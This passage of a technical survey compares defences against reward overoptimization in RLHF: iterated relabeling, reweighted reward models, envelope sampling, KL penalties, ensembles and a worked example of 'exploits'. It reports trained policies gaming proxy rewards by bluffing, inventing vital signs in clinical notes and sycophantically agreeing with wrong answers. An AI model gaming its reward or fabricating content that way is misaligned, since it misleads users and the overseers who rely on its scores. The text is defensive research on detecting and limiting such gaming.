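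A small change to the sampling would supply the measurement. If each pair contained one response from the new policy and one from its predecessor, the same labels could be used to estimate a win rate and then to train the next reward model. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to calculate a useful ratio. Wolf and colleagues' experiments don't include such a test.

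### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds on AlpacaFarm, the dataset of general instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labelers and labeled 1,000 pairs per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, they trained the policy for 6,000 steps and tested it on 2,000 held-out instructions during training. Most results come from eight random seeds, but one setting used four.

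They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round, an equal sample from every round, or all rounds pooled | Pooling was best |
| Reward model for training | Latest, mean of all, minimum of all, or average of their parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Original, latest, or a blend of parameters | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

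In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergence with every way of choosing the comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the original each time. Pooling helped most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so the penalty at 200 nats was just 0.02 reward points and did little to prevent the first-round collapse.

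Labeling the responses that optimization produces helps even when the reward model's training set doesn't grow. The option that used only the latest comparisons trained its round-four reward model on 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in round one, yet it avoided the collapse.

Pooling also gives the reward model four times as much data by the last round. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the extra data may explain much of pooling's advantage. The experiments don't include a control with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would help settle this. Pooling may also prevent forgetting. If a retrained reward model stops the policy from bluffing, the next batch contains no bluffs, and a reward model trained only on that batch could overrate them again.

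Combining reward models didn't match pooling their data when the models were small. With 160 million parameters, combining them by mean or minimum worked much better and came close to the pooled result by round four.

Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimized again in round two, and their average gold scores were no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Their responses had also become less varied, which limited further training. Blending parameters gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. A trust-region method also continues from its latest design, but only after checking that the design is an improvement. A similar rejection rule might have kept the overoptimized policies from becoming starting points.

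Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every setting after four rounds. Even with pooling, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL.

More rounds of labelling and retraining don't guarantee that the reward model converges. Wolf and colleagues consider a theorem about predictions that change the data they are tested on. Under its conditions, repeated retraining approaches a stable reward model, which stays the same when retrained on responses from the policy it produced. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in those responses. This condition generally fails because reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour.

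### Reweighting old labels

Fresh labels cost time and money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original ones. They retrain the reward model as the policy changes, giving each old comparison the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Here π is the current policy and π_ref is the policy that generated the pair. At the peak in the bluff example, a comparison between a bluff and a good answer has a weight of about 21, and one between a plain answer and a good one has a weight of about 0.9.

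The weights matter because a reward model of limited size can't fit every comparison perfectly. They make training find the best compromise for the current policy's responses instead of the original policy's. As the number of comparisons grows, the weighted reward model's loss on those responses approaches the lowest that a model of its kind can reach. With *N* comparisons, the bound on the excess loss includes a term proportional to *W*/√*N*, where *W* is the largest weight. If *W* grows tenfold, keeping that term the same takes 100 times as many comparisons.

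To limit this noise, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. A pair that has become a million times as probable then counts at most 1.4% more than one whose probability is unchanged. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, and each time they also reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy.

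An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled the data and judged the results against reference responses.

| Policy | Task | Ordinary RL | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B | Instructions | 21.3% | 24.5% |
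| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Instructions | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, and the others have one each.

Much of the improvement probably comes from moving the reference policy. In a separate test on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The corrected reward model therefore added about 4 points, but this result comes from a single seed, and the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was 2 to 3 points. Because the weights were so close to uniform, the test also provides little evidence about the effect of strong reweighting.

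The clearest evidence for strong reweighting comes from a toy problem in which the policy chose points on a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. Training with unflattened weights kept the reward model accurate near the current policy and came close to the best possible policy in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

### Using the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, another repair that needs no new human labels. Its reward model reads the response as usual, but also receives the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes for each token. An attention module combines the two, and a scoring head turns the result into a reward.

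After each policy update, R2M retrains only the reward model's attention module and scoring head. For each prompt, it trains on the two responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. Responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training, so a second term in the loss widens the differences between their scores.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

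| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Scoring head retrained on the model's own rankings | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The comparison with noise suggests that the hidden states supply useful information. R2M also raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. On held-out comparisons from the dialogue dataset, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. That test used the dataset's responses, so it doesn't show how accurate the reward model was on the policy's own responses.

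R2M has no outside check on its training pairs. If the reward model confidently scores bluffs highest, each bluff becomes the preferred response in its pair, and retraining strengthens the mistake.

Reweighting can make a rare response count more, but it can't supply a judgement of a response that labelers never saw. If the comparisons contain no bluffs, reweighting them can't show that the reward model overrates bluffs. A language model gives every possible response some probability, which is all that reweighting requires in theory, but a finite dataset can still leave responses out. The developer has to get those responses labeled to learn about them.

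### Choosing which responses to label

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which responses a developer should label when the budget covers only a few expert judgements. The developer starts with an automated judge, collects true rewards for a sample of responses, uses them to correct the judge, and then trains against the corrected judge.

Let ρ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label, *r̂* the corrected score and λ the tilt strength. Regret here is the shortfall in true reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence, compared with the policy obtained by tilting toward the true reward. To calculate it, mix the two rewards as (1 − *t*)*r̂* + *tr*, and call the corresponding tilted policy π_*t*. Then

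$$\text{regret} = \lambda\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(r-\hat r)\,dt$$

So the remaining errors matter only on responses that these policies give. The developer measures errors under ρ instead. If no response is more than *C* times as probable under any π_*t* as under ρ, each variance in the integral is at most *C* times the variance under ρ. Since 1 − *t* integrates to ½,

$$\text{regret} \ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\, C\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(r - \hat r)$$

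*C* is the coverage factor, and the variance is the recalibration error. If the trained policy gives a response 10% of the time and ρ gives it 0.01% of the time, *C* is at least 1,000. The loss could then be large even if the error on the labeled sample is small.

The developer can't calculate *C* without knowing the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every reward function within a chosen distance of the judge. For each response, they find the highest probability that any policy tilted toward one of these rewards could give it. Envelope sampling draws responses in proportion to these maximum probabilities. This minimizes the worst-case coverage factor, because the largest ratio of maximum probability to sampling probability can't be below the average ratio, and proportional sampling makes all the ratios equal.

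Suppose the judge's error can differ by at most *S* between any two responses. If a response has probability *q* under the policy optimized against the current judge, its maximum probability is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,e^{-\lambda S}}$$

(The full method also limits the variance of the error, which changes the formula for some responses.) To draw from the envelope, the developer samples from the judge-optimized policy and discards many of the common responses. With λ*S* = 3, the developer keeps 84% of the draws of a response with probability 1%, but 9% of the draws of a response with probability 50%.

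This can be slow when λ*S* is large. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, each sample took about 240,000 draws. Fine-tuning a policy with a bonus for rare responses avoids the discarded draws, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have only shown that this works in small problems where they could list every output.

### A model with rare bad outputs

A simple model shows how much the choice of which outputs to label can matter. The policy can produce one good output and *K* bad ones, and the bad ones share a total probability ε under the base policy. The judge overrates every bad output equally, and a label corrects only the output it belongs to. Optimization is strong enough that any uncorrected bad output is dangerous.

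Suppose 100 bad outputs have a total probability of 0.01. With up to about 7,140 labels from the base policy, at least 12 of them remain unlabeled with 95% probability. About 1,535 labels from the envelope are enough to find all 100 with 95% probability. With 71 labels or fewer, every sampling rule leaves at least 12 unlabeled.

The figure for the base policy is only a lower bound on the number of labels needed. Each of the 100 bad outputs appears on average once in 10,000 draws, so finding them all with 95% confidence would take about 76,000 labels.

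In this model, the gain comes from sampling the kinds of responses that optimization favors, and the envelope's extra correction for rare responses adds nothing. The judge-optimized policy produces each bad output with probability at least 1 in 200, so by the same argument about 1,520 of its responses are enough. Iterated RLHF would also collect its next labels from this policy.

The envelope's correction helps when the judge overrates some outputs much more than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs overrated by different amounts, the optimized policy concentrated on the worst one. After 64 labels from that policy, regret was above 3.4, compared with about 4 without any correction. Envelope labels brought it below 0.2. Iterated RLHF could find such errors one after another, but each would need a new training run.

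### Clinical notes and sycophancy

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested envelope sampling on a model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits. The judge scored how complete a note was, so it rewarded notes that included vital signs nobody had measured. In one visit, the clinician said only that the vital signs looked "completely normal". The note listed figures for blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and the judge gave it full marks.

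GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician reviewer. Another language model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight reviewed notes, and the note-writing model then trained against the revised judge. After 128 updates, 19.8% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs when the eight reviewed notes came from the base model, compared with 1.0% when they came from the envelope and 1.6% before training. Reviewer ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.563 with base-model notes, 0.658 with envelope notes and 0.651 before training. Envelope sampling therefore prevented most of the harm but did not clearly improve on the untrained model.

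In the other test, the user suggested a wrong answer to each trivia question, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's answer, so the researchers could calculate the effect of optimization exactly. Optimization against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

The table compares three places to collect labels. The clinical results are from 192 notes per method after 64 updates, and the trivia results were measured after 256 labels.

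| Source of labels | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Wrong trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 29 | 33.5% |
| Judge-optimized policy | 1 | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 4 | 2.1% |

Most of the benefit again came from labeling the optimized policy's responses. In the clinical test, the envelope and the optimized policy selected 17 of the same 24 notes across three runs.

The theory assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say "typically cannot be verified". If the developer sets *S* too low, the envelope may miss the errors that matter. If *S* is very high, sampling spreads almost evenly over rare responses, which for a language model are mostly gibberish.

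The clinical test also shows that *S* is hard to interpret for long responses. Judge scores and quality ratings both ran from 0 to 1, so the error could differ by at most 2 between notes. At the tilt strength of 10 used in the sampling formula, an *S* of 2 would leave the envelope almost identical to the judge-optimized policy, because every full-length note is so improbable. The researchers instead allowed values of *S* up to 256 and chose one that would make the sampler keep about 80% of draws, rather than basing it on an estimate of the judge's error.

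### Labels for testing and labels for training

Engineers face a similar choice when they decide which designs to test in a slow simulation. Booker and colleagues point out that the designs that most improve the objective may not be the ones that most improve the surrogate's accuracy. Their search step can therefore include designs that the surrogate doesn't predict to be better, if evaluating them would make later searches more accurate.

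For a policy, the two purposes require different samples. An acceptance test needs responses in the proportions that users would see, while envelope sampling deliberately oversamples rare ones. In the trivia test, half of the envelope's draws were wrong answers, although the base model was wrong only 3.1% of the time. A developer who treated those draws as an ordinary sample would greatly overestimate the error rate.

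Envelope sampling improves the surrogate but, unlike Booker and colleagues' framework, includes no acceptance test. A developer who used every label to correct the judge would still not have measured whether the trained policy was better than the one it replaced.

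## The defences compared on one small example

In the example with bluffs, the reward model overrated 1% of responses by 3 points. A more extreme case shows the differences between the defences more clearly. Suppose a policy gives plain answers, good answers and exploits. Exploits are harmful responses that the reward model scores far above the other two. The numbers are hypothetical.

| | Plain | Good | Exploit |
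|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −3 |

This reward model would pass the usual checks. Under the reference policy, its scores correlate at 0.90 with true reward, and it ranks 99.6% of pairs correctly, not counting pairs of the same type.

### Choosing a penalty

A KL penalty determines how far the policy moves along the exponential tilt.

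| Tilt strength | KL (nats) | Exploits | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.403 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.543 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.749 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 14.5% | 1.219 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 45.7% | 2.278 | −0.918 |

True reward peaks at 0.540 near a strength of 0.85, which corresponds to a β of about 1.17 or a budget of 0.13 nats. The developer can't locate this peak from the proxy reward alone, because the proxy column would be the same if exploits were really worth 4 points, in which case the developer should keep optimizing.

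Setting β too low is much more harmful than setting it too high. With a β of 1, the policy scores only 0.01 below the peak, but with a β of 0.5 it does far worse than the reference policy.

A chi-squared penalty does much better here, because it weights responses linearly by score. With a threshold of 0, the policy gives 99% good answers and 1% exploits, for a true reward of 0.96. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.92 nats. The exponential tilt with the same divergence has a true reward of only 0.13, so in this case the form of the penalty matters more than the divergence. The developer still can't use the proxy to choose the threshold, and a threshold near 4 leaves only exploits.

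### Testing each step

Suppose the developer measures true reward and applies Dakota's sample rules to the tilt strength, starting with a step of 0.5. The last column shows how many responses from each policy must be graded for the actual change to equal two standard errors, assuming graders score every response correctly.

| Step | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Decision | Grades per policy |
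|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.106 | 0.76 | Accept, double | 200 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.675 | −0.295 | −0.44 | Reject, halve | 100 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.206 | 0.027 | 0.13 | Accept, halve | 5,200 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.179 | −0.087 | −0.49 | Reject, halve | 900 |

Every further step from 1 would lower true reward, so training ends there with 93% of the gain available on this path. The first ratio barely exceeds the 0.75 threshold for doubling the step. If it had fallen just below, the developer would have gone straight from 0.5 to 1 and finished at the same policy with one fewer test.

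A stricter rule that accepted only steps with ratios above 0.25 would reject the step to 1, accept a step to 0.75 and stop there. True reward would then be 0.536, slightly higher than before.

Most of the grading goes into confirming a gain of 0.027. With only 400 grades per policy, the developer would almost certainly still reject the step to 1.5. They would wrongly reject the step to 1 about 29% of the time, but that mistake does little harm. A fairly small test can prevent the serious failure, even though it can't measure the ratio precisely.

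### Filtering on two measurements

A filter that uses true reward as the objective and the exploit rate as the violation accepts strengths 0.5 and 1. It rejects 1.5, which has more exploits and less true reward than either. Because exploits become more common at every step along this path, the filter accepts a policy only if its true reward is the highest so far, which is the same as testing true reward alone. The two tests could differ if the developer also tried changes that reduced both exploits and true reward.

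With a margin, the filter's result can depend on the units used for the exploit rate. Suppose a new policy with more exploits must raise the objective by 0.01 times its violation. If the developer records the exploit rate as a proportion, strength 1 passes easily. If they record it in percentage points, strength 1 fails because its true reward is 0.529 and it needs 0.534. Although the filter has no penalty weight, its margin still sets how much the objective must rise for a given violation.

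When proxy reward is the objective and violation has no cap, the filter accepts every step in the table under either choice of units. The final policy produces exploits 46% of the time.

### Lowering the exploit's score

A conservative estimate changes the path itself. If it lowers the exploit's score from 4 to 0, true reward rises to 0.64 at a strength of 1, 0.83 at 2 and 0.99 at 5, and approaches 1 as the tilt gets stronger. Lowering the score only to 2 delays the fall in true reward, which peaks at 0.79 near a strength of 2.4. The deduction must be at least 3 points to stop exploits from outscoring good answers and taking over.

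Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that connects the usual ways of combining an ensemble. For *k* reward models with scores *r̂*₁ to *r̂*ₖ, the lowered score is

$$\tilde r(y) = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-\hat r_i(y)/\beta}\right)$$

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Hahami and colleagues infer from this that using the mean assumes uncertainty is irrelevant, using the minimum assumes the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and using the variance penalty assumes the scores are roughly normal. They use the KL coefficient for β, which leaves no extra setting to tune, but note that the two don't have to be equal.

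Suppose four of five reward models give the exploit a score of 5 and the fifth gives it 0, while all five agree on the other responses. The exploit's mean score is 4, so averaging the models changes nothing. In the exponential tilt, the formula multiplies the exploit's probability by the harmonic mean of the factors each model would apply. This mean can't exceed five times the smallest factor. The dissenting model's factor is the smallest, at 1, so the exploit can't become more than five times as probable before renormalization, however strong the tilt. True reward is then 0.63 at a strength of 1 and 0.83 at 2.

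The normal approximation works less well for such lopsided scores. At a strength of 2, it gives the exploit a score of −1, lower than any of the five models' scores. With five models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues.

If all five models give the exploit a score of 4, each of these rules also returns 4, and training proceeds as in the original table. Afrin and Shihab proved that an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error that all its models share.

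### Labeling new responses

Relabeling can find the exploit if it appears in the sample. A batch of 100 labels includes at least one exploit about 10% of the time if the responses come from the reference policy, 44% at a strength of 0.5, and 96% at a strength of 1. Reaching 96% with the reference policy's responses would take about 3,200 labels.

Suppose one labeled exploit is enough to correct the score of every response of its type, and the developer then trains to a strength of 2. Average true reward is 0.76 if the 100 labels came from the policy at strength 1, and −0.75 if they came from the reference policy. Real retraining might need many more than one example, and 100 responses at strength 1 contain only about three exploits on average.

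Envelope sampling would need only about 8 labels for the same 96% chance, because a third of its samples would be exploits. This assumes the developer allows for errors that differ by 7 points between responses, which is the true spread here but would be unknown in practice.

The trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues is the closest published match to this example. The judge rewarded agreement with the user's wrong answer, which the reference policy gave 3.1% of the time. The table shows the share of wrong answers after optimization at four tilt strengths.

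| Tilt strength | No labels | 64 labels from the reference policy | 64 labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

Labels from the reference policy hardly helped at any strength. Labeling all 116 possible answers took an average of 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from the judge-optimized policy and more than 14,000 from the reference policy. This test was less favorable to labeling than the hypothetical case, because each label corrected only one answer instead of every exploit.

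### Changing the numbers

The location of the peak depends heavily on the hypothetical numbers. If exploits were 100 times rarer, true reward would peak at 0.80 near a strength of 2.1. Exploits would also be much harder to find, since 100 labels at a strength of 1 would include an exploit only 3% of the time. If exploits were worthless instead of harmful, with a true reward of 0, the peak would be 0.65 near a strength of 1.3. The label counts, the advantage of the chi-squared penalty and the exact sequence of accepted steps also depend on the hypothetical numbers.

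Other conclusions hold more generally. Proxy reward rises along the tilt whatever the true rewards are, as long as the policy's responses differ in score. A KL penalty, a ratio test and a filter can only select a policy on the path that the proxy defines, so none can do better than the best policy on that path. Conservative estimates and relabeling can change the path, but only if they detect the proxy's error.

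None of the defences works if the graders make the same mistake as the reward model. If the graders also gave exploits a score of 4, every ratio would be 1, the filter would detect no exploits, and new labels would confirm the faulty scores.

### Published comparisons

Researchers have compared several of these defences on language models, but none of the comparisons described here includes a ratio test or a filter. Each comparison also comes from the developers of one of the methods compared.

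*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares KL penalties with conservative scores. With 25% of the labels wrong, the conservative scores matched or beat the average single reward model at every KL coefficient tested. The advantage was largest when the KL penalty was small.

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO, which steers the policy away from unfamiliar tokens, with five alternatives, including a KL penalty, two conservative ensembles and a method that holds proxy reward near a target. The last method kept proxy reward near its target, but gold reward continued to change, so a fixed proxy score did not reliably mark where overoptimization begins.

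Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared their method with BSPO, an ensemble with a variance penalty, and an adversarial method. Their method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response across the group's average score, and gives less weight in training to responses that need only a small change. It had the highest win rate in most settings, measured with a gold reward model, and it needs no extra labels or reward models. But an exploit with a very high score is far above the average, so the method reduces the exploit's weight only if the reward model's internal representation of it is also very unusual.

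*From Curiosity to Caution* uses an exact check of the answer as the true reward, so it does not need a gold model. Its method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses to school mathematics problems. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unfamiliar, and the method subtracts the error from the response's score. The table shows accuracy under best-of-*n*, first at the best *n* and then at *n* = 512.

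| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K, the dataset that supplied the problems used to train the network. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best. A conservative correction may therefore be too weak when the reward model is very unreliable on a task.

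### Costs and weaknesses

The label counts below come from the three-response example.

| Defence | What it measures | Main assumption | How it fails | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distance from the reference policy | The developer has chosen a suitable β | A small β lets exploits take over | None to apply, but choosing β well requires true-reward measurements |
| Ratio test | Actual and predicted gains | Graders judge responses correctly | It stops at a peak that may be far below the best policy | 200 to 10,400 per step for both policies |
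| Filter | True reward and exploit rate | Both measurements are reliable | It accepts every step if proxy reward is the objective | Similar to the ratio test, but more to measure rare exploits |
| Conservative estimate | Uncertainty in the score | Uncertainty is high where the score is too high | All the reward models share the error | None beyond the original comparisons |
| Relabeling | True reward of sampled responses | The sample contains exploits and retraining corrects them | Rare exploits escape the sample | About 100 at strength 1, or 3,200 from the reference policy, for a 96% chance of finding one |
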